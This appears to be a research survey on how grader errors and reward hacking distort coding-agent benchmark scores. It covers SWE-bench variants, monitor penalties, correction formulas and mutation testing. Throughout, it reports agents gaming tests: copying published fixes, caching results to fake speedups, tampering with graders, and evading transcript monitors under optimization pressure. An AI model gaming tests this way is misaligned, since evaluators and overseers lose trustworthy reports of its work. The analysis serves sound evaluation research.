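The team then scored both models on three benchmarks. It counted a pass as gamed if the attempt had triggered the monitor, and as clean otherwise. Adding the gamed and clean passes together gives the score based on the tests alone.

| Without monitor → with monitor | Clean passes | Gamed passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
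| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

On average, gamed passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The share of attempts that triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed, fell from 37.76% to 1.31%. But the overall pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored model. Without the monitor, test results could stay high during training even as clean passes dropped sharply towards the end.

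The main weakness of the experiment is that the same monitor determines the penalty and measures the results. A shortcut that it misses goes unpenalized in training and then counts as a clean pass, so training favours the gaming that these figures leave out. Desai and colleagues cite earlier research in which reading an agent's record caught gaming that tests missed, but worked less well once training optimized against it. The Qwen Team's regular updates to the list should help, but a more independent figure would need a second monitor that played no part in training.

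The rise in clean passes probably also overstates how much better the model became at programming. An attempt never counts as clean if the model looks up a fix, even if it could have written the fix itself. In the experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's clean passes rose from 44.9% to 70.5% after one added instruction, with no further training.

### What each defence leaves open

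*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark that combines many of the known defences. In each of its 69 tasks, an agent extends its own code through 5 to 15 steps. The grader has to run the agent's code, so the researchers treat that code as potentially hostile.

**Removing later history** prevents the kind of cheating that Datacurve and Poolside found. SWE-bench's maintainers now strip later versions from their tasks, but Cursor's copies predated the change, and any evaluator who reuses old copies still has the leak. Cursor's stricter setup hides the entire history until grading. This is safer, but it also hides the older versions that a programmer might read to learn why the code was written that way.

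**Cutting network access** keeps the agent away from published fixes. In 56 of the Multi-step SWE tasks, the agent can reach only the model that drives it. The other 13, which move old programs to newer frameworks, allow public network access. Neither cutting access nor removing later history can erase what a model remembers. With both in place, the models that Ludwig and colleagues tested still passed with help from a shortcut in 15% to 26% of runs. Zeng and colleagues also can't rule out memorization, because their tasks come from public projects.

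Models have fewer existing solutions to find or remember when tasks are original. Ludwig and colleagues ran the same models on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of original tasks. Under the usual instructions and with network access, the models attempted shortcuts in 56% to 89% of runs, but shortcuts helped them pass in at most 7.7%.

**Rebuilding from source** guards against an agent that leaves behind a finished program its source code wouldn't produce. The Multi-step SWE grader ignores that program and builds a new one from the source. The source may still be copied or hand the job to another program, so the grader checks for both.

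**Running the grader where the agent can't access it** protects the score from tampering. The Multi-step SWE grader runs in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the agent's files. The submitted code runs there without permission to change the score or read the expected answers, and the grader shuts down the agent's processes before it computes the result. These measures don't make the tests better at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code. An agent could still write code that only reproduces known answers, so some graders create new inputs at grading time, and others add altered versions of public tests.

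Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own graders during development. One submission that stored its earlier results appeared to make a function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. After each successful attack, the researchers added a check and tested it on both the attack and the reference solutions. These checks cover only the attacks they thought of, and a check that accepts the reference solutions could still reject other correct ones.

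Reading the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, can expose a shortcut that leaves no mark on the final code. How reliable this is depends on how obvious the gaming is. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that judges did poorly when they read one transcript at a time and better when they compared several. In the check by Ludwig and colleagues, people and model judges agreed 87.8% of the time on whether an agent had attempted a shortcut and 82.3% of the time on whether it had succeeded.

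Memory is especially hard to judge from a transcript, because a model can reproduce a fix from its training data without indicating where it came from. Researchers also disagree about whether this is gaming. Ludwig and colleagues count code that an agent reconstructs from memory as a shortcut, while Gui counts it as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began.

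## How do grader errors change scores and rankings?

The effect of grader errors on a score follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which an agent submits correct work. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong submissions that the grader passes. Let *b* be the false rejection rate, the share of correct submissions that it fails. The reported score is then:

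observed score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The first part comes from correct work that passes, and the second from wrong work that passes.

Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong solutions (*a* = 0.10) and fails 25% of correct ones (*b* = 0.25). An agent that truly solves 80% of its tasks scores 62%, with 60 points from correct solutions and 2 from wrong ones. An agent that truly solves 60% scores 49%, with 45 points from correct solutions and 4 from wrong ones. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 13.

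The same formula can be written as *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*), so the gap between any two agents' true rates is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.65. With this grader, an agent that solves nothing scores *a*, or 10%, and a perfect agent scores 1 − *b*, or 75%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*), about 29%. Agents below that rate score too high, and agents above it score too low. The same grader can therefore overstate the success rates of one year's models and understate those of their stronger successors.

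If both agents face the same error rates, their order stays the same but is harder to establish. If tasks are independent draws, separating 62% from 49% takes almost three times as many tasks as separating 80% from 60% with equal confidence. *SALUS* (2026) estimated that 37% of the development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, contain errors. At that rate, the ranking can't reliably separate the first system from the next 20. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) could not separate any of the 29 pairs of leading entries it compared. Those entries may be about equally good, but a compressed scale makes that harder to determine.

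### When error rates differ between models

Rankings can reverse if the grader treats two agents differently:

| | True success rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 10% | 25% | 55.5% |
| Agent B | 62% | 20% | 10% | 63.4% |

Agent B appears 8 points better than agent A but is actually 8 points worse. The grader's error rates could differ between the two agents if, for example, B games the grader more often, which raises *a*, or remembers the function names that the hidden tests expect, which lowers *b*.

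*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a real reversal on an agent benchmark whose grader mistakenly read the reference solution's state. Correcting the verdicts on 4,320 runs by four agents on 30 tasks lowered the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. All 1,244 changed verdicts went from pass to fail. The faulty grader had therefore accepted 83% of the wrong runs, enough to shrink the gaps between agents to about a sixth of their true size.

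Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led with 98.0%, but its 0.28-point lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to show which agent was better. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest score, 73.1%. The agents' scores fell by different amounts, from 24.0 to 33.6 points, so subtracting the average error from every score would have wrongly kept DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in first place.

### Correcting a score

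An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

*p* = (observed score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the agent that scored 62%, this gives 0.52/0.65, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The evaluator estimates *a* and *b* from a calibration set, which is a sample of submissions that people have also graded.

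The correction works only if the grader does better than guessing. If *a* + *b* = 1, the grader passes correct and wrong work equally often, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, the correction magnifies errors in the observed score. With *a* and *b* both at 0.45, a one-point error changes the corrected score by ten points.

Even a decent grader needs a fairly large calibration set. Suppose people identify 40 correct patches and the grader has rejected 10 of them. The best estimate of *b* is 25%, but its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. With *a* fixed at 10%, an observed score of 62% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 68% to an impossible 104%. Impossible results also occurred when *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on a model judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue.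 For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

The correction formula cannot lower a score when the grader flags no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a model judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. This corresponds to an observed success rate of 100%, for which the formula can only return 100% or more.

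The most serious problem for rankings is using one pair of error rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration set for every model assumes the grader errs equally often on each model's work. If an evaluator corrects both agents' scores in the table with A's error rates, A gets its true 70% but B gets 82%, and B's false lead grows from 8 points to 12.

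Calibrating separately for each model avoids this but requires more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tested this approach on two experimental conditions instead of two models. An automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points between them. Separate corrections reduced the difference to 3.2 points, while a model rater that labelled all 300 answers put it at 7.0. With 48 calibration labels per condition, the corrected result was too uncertain to rule out a difference of zero.

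### Retrying until something passes

Developers often let a model try again until its code passes the tests. If the tests sometimes accept wrong code, this produces more correct answers and more wrong ones together. Take a model that is right 30% of the time, and a grader with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0. On each attempt, the grader accepts a correct answer with probability 0.30 and a wrong one with probability 0.07. Only 81% of accepted answers are therefore correct, and further attempts don't improve that share:

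| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Accepted answer is correct | Accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 30% | 7% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% | 19% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 19% |

The score reaches 100% even though almost one in five answers is wrong. A stronger model that gets 85% right on its first attempt stays ahead no matter how much compute the weaker model uses.

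*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests from two collections of short programming exercises as the grader, and much larger test suites to check which accepted answers were correct. Even with unlimited retries, several of the weaker models of the time could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. In an experiment that counted the harm of a wrong answer as four times the benefit of a correct one, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models.

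Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted. The formula predicts this pattern even if the tests have the same error rates for every model, because a weaker model submits more wrong answers that the tests could accept. With the grader above, 19% of accepted answers are wrong for a model with a true rate of 30%, but only 2% for a model with a true rate of 80%. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tests were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a weaker model.

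Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes retrying riskier. Suppose the 30% model is right 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. After one attempt, 81% of its accepted answers are still correct. But with unlimited retries, the grader eventually accepts a wrong answer on every task the model can't do, and only 47% of accepted answers are correct. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false acceptances accumulated on the hard ones.

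The examples above assume that the tests never reject correct code. If false rejections happen at random, an agent can get correct code accepted by trying again, although a false rejection rate of 25% would lower the share of accepted code that is correct in the first example from 81% to 76%. Many false rejections aren't random. A test that requires a function name missing from the task description will reject an otherwise correct fix every time, unless the agent happens to guess the name.

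Benchmarks sometimes report retry scores themselves. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard for Datacurve's DeepSWE runs every task four times. Its main figure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass, but it also gives pass@4, the share of tasks for which at least one of the four attempts passes. With the grader above, the 30% model would score 84% on pass@4, though it would have produced a correct solution for only 76% of tasks.

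### How SWE-Bench Pro scores passed 80%

The best frontier model scored 80.3% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. If models always failed broken tasks, no score could exceed about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken, and those passes account for at least 10 points of its score.

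A broken task can be easier to pass than a sound one if its tests check too little. OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes tasks like this, which could account for some of the extra passes.

Agents can still pass overly strict tests by following the project's conventions to the expected behaviour, or by finding the published fix and copying it. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks flagged as overspecified, compared with 88% of the others. A model that passed 31% of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro and every sound one would score about 79%. A model that missed one sound task in twenty would need to pass 46% of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Copying probably helped, since Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Cursor made published fixes harder to reach.

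Morph, a company with a commercial interest in coding agents, lists a later record of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of vendor-reported scores. To score that high, the model must have passed at least two thirds of the broken tasks.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is also hard to interpret. If the error rates stayed constant, the true improvement was larger than 57 points, because grader errors compress differences. But if newer models were better at finding published fixes, *a* rose over the same period, and some of the 57 points came from finding those fixes rather than from better programming.

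### Faults that move every score

Many grading faults affect all agents in roughly the same way. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found 28 defects in its tasks. Twelve had appeared after release, as the outside software that the tasks depend on changed. The repairs changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order. A buyer choosing between two neighbouring agents could still have picked the wrong one.

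Changing the grader can shift scores without changing rankings. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) compared verdicts from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same agents' work. One grader's scores were about 11.5 points higher than the other's, but both ranked the agents identically. A company that requires a score of, say, 80% before it deploys an agent would have to set a new threshold whenever it changed graders.

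Requiring unstated names can distort a comparison, even though every agent has to guess the same name. *ALIAS* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 relied on memorized examples when writing in TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system should behave. On 64 tasks, the grader required a name that the description didn't give. The model passed 12.5% of the time with the original names and never after the researchers had changed them. When the researchers graded behaviour instead of names, it passed 22.8% of the time with the original names and 20.3% with the new ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The name requirement had made the model's success seem to depend entirely on memory, because the model could sometimes recall an original name but had no way to guess a new one.

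The obvious repair is to tell the agent the names, but deciding how much else to tell it is harder. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studied this on five benchmarks. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent must write a function that detects a computer's language settings. A minimal hint gives the function's name (`get_best_parsable_locale`), file and inputs. A full hint, thirteen times as long, also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the study, minimal hints raised success without revealing any of the solution, according to a model judge. Adding descriptions raised it further by revealing part of the answer.

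In the formula, the short hint mainly lowers *b*, while the long hint also raises *p* by making the task easier. So a higher score after such a repair doesn't show how many correct patches the old grader was rejecting.

The study's short hints list only new names that the code defines and the tests use, or the reverse. On 131 Pro tasks, these hints averaged 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a rule modelled on the benchmark's own hints. Most of the extra names did little for the score, as GPT 5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of tasks with the shortest list and between 70.2% and 72.5% with the three longer ones.

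### Faults that depend on the agent's habits

A fault is more dangerous for rankings when it depends on how an agent works. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports one on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models under different harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and manages its loop). In one set of tasks, an agent must change airline bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader compares the database with the expected result.

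The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, for example when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The leaderboard's general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit before the conversation formally ended. Only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, compared with 98% for a harness written for this benchmark. The leaderboard recorded the rest as failures, including any in which the agent had completed the task correctly, so the false rejection rate for those conversations was 100%.

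Liu graded the missing conversations from their saved records, without rerunning any agents. Across nine models, the general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, which turned a 13-point deficit into a tie with the other harness. Individual rankings changed less, and the two harnesses swapped places for only one of the nine models. Among 27 separate runs, 48 of the 351 pairs changed order, but each run had only about 41 relevant tasks, so many of those pairs were probably too close to rank.

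The tie also depends on the benchmark's own rule. Some tasks should leave the database unchanged, and on these the rule passes any agent that changes nothing. Most of the 13-point gain came from these tasks. On tasks that required a change, the general-purpose harness rose only from 28% to 33%. That smaller gain is more convincing because each of the 23 conversations that produced it contained the required change.

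Even an announced grader fix can change a ranking. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, the maintainers published new grading code for banking tasks and warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. The new code reversed the order of 4 of 136 pairs of submissions and moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

These agents handle customer requests and don't write software, so the effects may differ in size for coding agents, but the same mechanism can apply. SWE-Bench Pro's old grader failed 44 runs because the agents' edits to an example file conflicted with the grader's own edits. An agent that tended to leave such files alone would have avoided those failures, whether or not its code was better.

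### Why models spread further apart on DeepSWE

Models' scores are further apart on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro, and Datacurve's audit suggests that better grading on DeepSWE could be the reason. The audit's error figures for Pro are 8.5% and 24%. If these are shares of all trials, and half the trials passed, then *a* would be about 25% and *b* about 37%, and gaps between models would shrink to 39% of their true size. On DeepSWE, the same calculation gives 97% of their true size. The same true difference between two models would then look about two and a half times as large on DeepSWE as on Pro.

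That estimate can't apply to every model. A score can't exceed 1 − *b* unless the grader passes wrong work more often than correct work, so the grader rejected at most about 20% of the correct work from a model that scored 80.3% on Pro. Either error rates differ between models or Datacurve's 30 tasks were unusually bad.

DeepSWE's grader may also make more errors than Datacurve's figures suggest. *TestJack* (2026) classified the prompts of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified. This doesn't directly contradict Datacurve's low error rates, because an unclear prompt causes a false rejection only if the official tests check the unclear point.

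Harder tasks could produce the wider spread without any difference in grading. A task that almost every model can do barely separates them. *Benchmark Factory* built 57 deliberately trivial tasks, each a change of one to five lines in a single file. Models passed between 91% and 95% of them, and no two models differed by more than three tasks. If Pro's sound tasks have become easy for frontier models, the models' scores on those tasks will be close together even with a perfect grader.

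Differences in harness also complicate comparisons between Pro and DeepSWE scores. Epoch AI notes that all current DeepSWE entries use the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, whereas companies often report Pro scores from their own. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, depending on the harness. A company with a weaker model and a well-tuned harness could therefore close much of the gap with a stronger model on Pro, but lose that advantage on DeepSWE.

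The wider spread is therefore weak evidence that DeepSWE grades better. A stronger test would keep the models, tasks and harness fixed and change only the grader.

### How the scoring rule changes the headline

A headline score can also depend on how test verdicts are combined, even when every verdict is correct. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Each of its 101 assignments begins with a short handoff note, and the agent has to find the remaining requirements by questioning colleagues and reading workplace records. Hidden tests then check the code. The two best of eleven models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

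KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 finished seven, so first and second place differ by one assignment when agents are ranked by completed assignments. The same runs could be reported as showing that the best agents do nearly two thirds of the work or that they fail more than nine assignments in ten.

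All-or-nothing scoring turns moderate success on the parts of an assignment into a very low score for the whole. An agent that got each of six independent parts right 63% of the time would complete only 6% of assignments. But the parts don't seem to be independent. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, its test pass rate was about 16 percentage points higher. With six independent parts, that should have raised completion to about 24%, but completion didn't change.

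The extra passes must have gone almost entirely to assignments that still failed something else. Carelessness by the agents is one likely reason, since 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests. Unfair tests would produce the same pattern, because one impossible test is enough to fail an assignment.

Completed assignments are the relevant figure for a manager who needs code that requires no further work. A developer who plans to finish the code may learn more from the share of tests passed, but passing 63% of the tests doesn't mean that 63% of the work is done, and code that lacks one essential part may be useless.

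All-or-nothing scoring also makes correct work more likely to fail because of a grader error. Suppose an assignment has 20 tests, and each wrongly fails correct work 2% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect submission would fail about a third of the time, whereas under partial credit it would lose an average of 2% of its score. All-or-nothing scoring also makes a submission with several mistakes less likely to pass. If a submission has two mistakes, and the test for each independently misses it 10% of the time, the submission passes 1% of the time.

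## Do stricter tests make the verdict more trustworthy?

Adding a test to a grader can only turn a pass into a fail. Stricter tests can therefore catch wrong patches that used to pass, but a correct patch that an unfair test already rejects will still fail. If the new tests are unfair too, they reject even more correct work.

### How to strengthen a test suite

The shop that wanted 10% off every order above $100 had one hidden test, a $150 order that should come to $135. Suppose this is the reference solution:

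```
def final_price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

A programmer who wants better tests can start with coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during testing. The test with the $150 order never runs the last line. A second test, in which an $80 order stays at $80, runs that line and brings coverage to 100%.

Full coverage shows that every line ran, but a test can run a faulty line and still pass. Programmers look for such cases with mutation testing. They make copies of the reference solution, put one deliberate mistake in each, and run the tests on these mutants. If a mutant passes every test, they write a new test that it fails.

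| Order | Reference solution | Mutant that subtracts a flat $15 | Mutant that also discounts an order of exactly $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 (original test) | $135 | $135 | $135 |
| $80 (added for coverage) | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| $200 (added for the first mutant) | $180 | $185 | $180 |
| $100 (added for the second mutant) | $100 | $100 | $90 |

Both mutants pass the first two tests, even though those tests run every line. The test with the $200 order catches one mutant, and the test with the $100 order catches the other. Finally, the programmer runs all four tests on the reference solution to confirm that it still passes.

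Some mutants are correct. A copy that computes `total - total / 10` charges customers the same amount, so the tests should accept it. Someone has to decide whether each mutant violates the request or merely differs from the reference solution, and a wrong decision can lead to an unfair test. For example, ten per cent off $100.05 leaves $90.045. If the reference solution rounded that up to $90.05, a mutant that rounded it down to $90.04 would pass all four tests, and a fifth test could easily catch it. But the shop never specified how to round, so the fifth test would reject correct patches. Running the reference solution again wouldn't expose the problem, because the expected answer came from that solution.

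In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described the idea behind mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests catch them. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, an early effort to strengthen the tests for AI-written code. EvalPlus changes the test inputs instead of the program, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. It gave HumanEval, a collection of short function-writing exercises, about 80 times as many tests.

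That works well when the whole task is one function with simple inputs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that SWE-bench is harder to extend because a new test has to go in the right place in a large project and import the right parts of it.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

UTBoost uses a language model, GPT-4o, to choose where to add new tests and to write them. It runs them on the reference solution and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. When the results differ, two of the researchers examine the tests and the patches to decide whether the original tests were too weak. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits curves has to handle missing data. The original test has values missing from both *x* and *y*, and the new one has them missing only from *x*. One agent's patch passes the original test but stops with an error on the new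 one.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks. In total, it exposed 345 wrong patches on Verified and SWE-bench Lite, but some of those came from a separate repair to SWE-bench's grader, which misread some test logs, for instance when one test's entry ran over two lines. Fixing this exposed 79 of the 169 wrong patches on Verified, so nearly half the correction there had little to do with stricter tests. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the runner-up, and 11 of 45 entries changed rank.

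Some of the same researchers went much further with a second tool, which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and its tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for any that depend on details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
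2. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that don't yet run.
3. GPT-5 writes mutants that pass the original tests. Three model judgments then decide by majority whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference solution.
4. If the tests accept a wrong mutant, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If they reject an equivalent one, GPT-5 loosens the tests responsible.

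In one task, Astropy has to accept the missing-data marker `NO` in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant accepts only `NO` and `no`. The original tests use only those two spellings, so the mutant passes until someone adds a test with `No`. That test is fair because the issue asks for every variation.

Yu, Cao and colleagues reran 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, using new tests. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.56 points. The first-place entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

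UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, in 10 tasks. Mutation accounts for just part of that difference. GPT-5's first batch of tests, written before any work on coverage or mutants, caught wrong patches in 190 tasks. Coverage raised the number to 198 and mutation to 251. Much of the improvement over UTBoost may therefore come from using a stronger model to write the tests, although the two tools also differ in other ways.

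### Did the ranking really change?

All 30 entries changed rank under the new tests, according to Yu, Cao and colleagues' conference slides. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 8.4 points originally separated the first entry from the thirtieth. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 of the same entries while lowering the average score by only 0.7 points.

The rank correlation between the old and new orders is more informative. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's. The stricter tests also lowered agents' scores unevenly, by 10.6 to 18.4 points. OpenHands with GPT-5 lost the least and rose from 20th place to 11th.

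The ranking changed much less in a second comparison, which used 29 model configurations with the same simple tools. Their original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and no configuration moved more than three places. Stricter tests mostly rearranged agents whose original scores were already close.

### Are the rejected patches wrong?

SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it fails the new tests, so its headline result depends on those tests being fair. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that for 53 of them, the new tests enforced details of the reference solution. One of these tasks concerns pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it tried to display certain values. The reference solution fixes the crash and also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required the text to be at most 42 characters, although the issue sets no limit and the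 display function's usual limit is 240.

The researchers repaired these tests before they calculated the final results. The repaired tests still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches. They reject about 11 patches per affected task, compared with 8 in other tasks, so some of them may still be unfair. Leaving out the 53 affected tasks would lower the share of rejected patches from about one in five to about one in six (17%), if those tasks had a typical number of passing patches.

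Other cases are open to argument. One Django task asks for a change in how the framework passes a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches that don't do this passed the original tests but fail a new one that uses a number as the password. Such a password would cause an error, but the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords. A careful programmer might convert the password anyway, so whether these patches are wrong depends on how much care the request implies.

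The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They reported in their paper that 82 had faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, but gave the figure as 75 in their slides. They had no category for correct or undecided patches. Wang and colleagues, who did allow for uncertainty, couldn't decide about most of the patches they examined by hand. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be well below a fifth if vague issues are read generously.

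### Better verdicts can give a worse score

Suppose the SWE-ABS tests are nevertheless perfect in one respect, in that they catch every wrong patch without rejecting any additional correct ones. The resulting scores could still be too low, because the original unfair tests remain in place. Aggarwal and Hu estimated that up to about 9% of the verdicts on 30 top Verified submissions were false rejections. Their 30 submissions may not be exactly the same as those used for SWE-ABS, but combining the two estimates shows what could happen:

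| Share of all verdicts | Original tests | With SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 14.6% | 0% |
| Correct patches rejected | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Total wrong verdicts | 23.6% | 9.0% |
| True success rate | 68.0% | 68.0% |

The stricter tests would remove more than half of the wrong verdicts, but the average score would go from 5.6 points too high to 9 points too low, because the two kinds of error would no longer partly cancel out. The stricter tests would therefore be better for a developer deciding whether to use a particular patch, while the original tests would give a more accurate estimate of how often these agents succeed.

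That last result depends on the 9% estimate, which is probably too high. If false rejections made up less than about 7.3% of verdicts, the stricter tests would also give the more accurate average. Either way, evaluators need to repair the unfair tests as well as add new ones to get a trustworthy score.

### Hard tasks can have weak tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried their method on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, chosen from those that at least one agent had passed. The new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch for 97 tasks (64.7%) and lowered the average score by 16.46 points. The best agent at the time scored 45.89% on Pro, 33 points below the best score on Verified. Although Pro was much harder for agents, its tests were no better at catching wrong patches.

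The corresponding figure for Verified was 50.2%, but the difference doesn't show that Pro's tests are weaker. The Verified figure includes tasks that no agent had passed, where stricter tests have nothing to reject. The researchers also describe inspecting the new tests for fairness only on Verified, so unfair tests could account for some of the 97.

The result still looks very different from OpenAI's audit of Pro, which named low coverage as the main fault in fewer than one task in ten. One reason is that SWE-ABS counts a task as soon as a new test rejects a single patch by any of 13 agents. OpenAI's reviewers saw only flagged tasks, and a task counted only if they considered low coverage its main fault. People also overlook gaps when they read tests. For example, UTBoost found 26 tasks with weak tests in Verified, even though OpenAI's developers had already screened them.

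Weak tests can make a task look easier than it is. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that the tests for 28.5% of 49 Verified tasks accepted a deliberately wrong patch. Across 134 model submissions, pass rates averaged 14 points higher on those tasks than on tasks that people had rated equally difficult but that had stronger tests. With so few tasks, other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap, and testing more models on the same tasks wouldn't fix this.

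### Selecting hard tasks also selects faulty ones

Unfair tests make an easy task look hard. The Qwen Team studied this in *The Verification Horizon* with an agent that judges the quality of tasks. The agent explores each project, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Some of the faulty tasks it looks for have instructions only a few words long, or refer to private Slack discussions. Others have tests that expect a typo from the original code.

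The team used these judgments of SWE-ReBench, another collection of repository tasks, to find that faulty tasks cluster among those its model never solved. A model judge might mistake a hard task for an unclear one, which would exaggerate this pattern. The judge agreed with human reviewers less often on whether the tests matched the instructions than on whether the instructions were clear. But Aggarwal and Hu found the same pattern, as did the SWE-Gym study.

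Benchmark builders often want tasks that current models can't solve, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a pool of 1,000 tasks includes 100 that no agent can pass because the tests are unfair. If a model solves half of the other 900, the unfair tasks make up 18% of the tasks it fails. If a stronger model solves 90% of the fair tasks, that share rises to 53%. Builders who kept only the tasks a model failed would therefore get a worse benchmark by using the stronger model to select them, although low scores would make the benchmark look difficult.

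Selecting for difficulty also tends to remove tasks with weak tests, since models pass those more easily. The remaining tests would be stricter on average, even though nobody had improved them, so the benchmark may accept fewer wrong patches and reject more correct ones.

Removing faulty tasks also helped training. The Qwen Team's model improved more on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro when trained on the filtered tasks, and did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The unsolvable tasks had been using up attempts without giving the model a useful reward.

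### Testing what the software does

A benchmark's builders can make a test fair by telling the agent every detail the test enforces. SWE-Bench Pro does this with a list of requirements. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, those lists often go far beyond what the tests need. In one task from the email program Tutanota, Claude's analysis found that the tests covered the core function but not several extra implementation details in the requirements, so an agent could ignore those details and still pass. Longer instructions can therefore prevent false rejections but create more opportunities for false acceptances.

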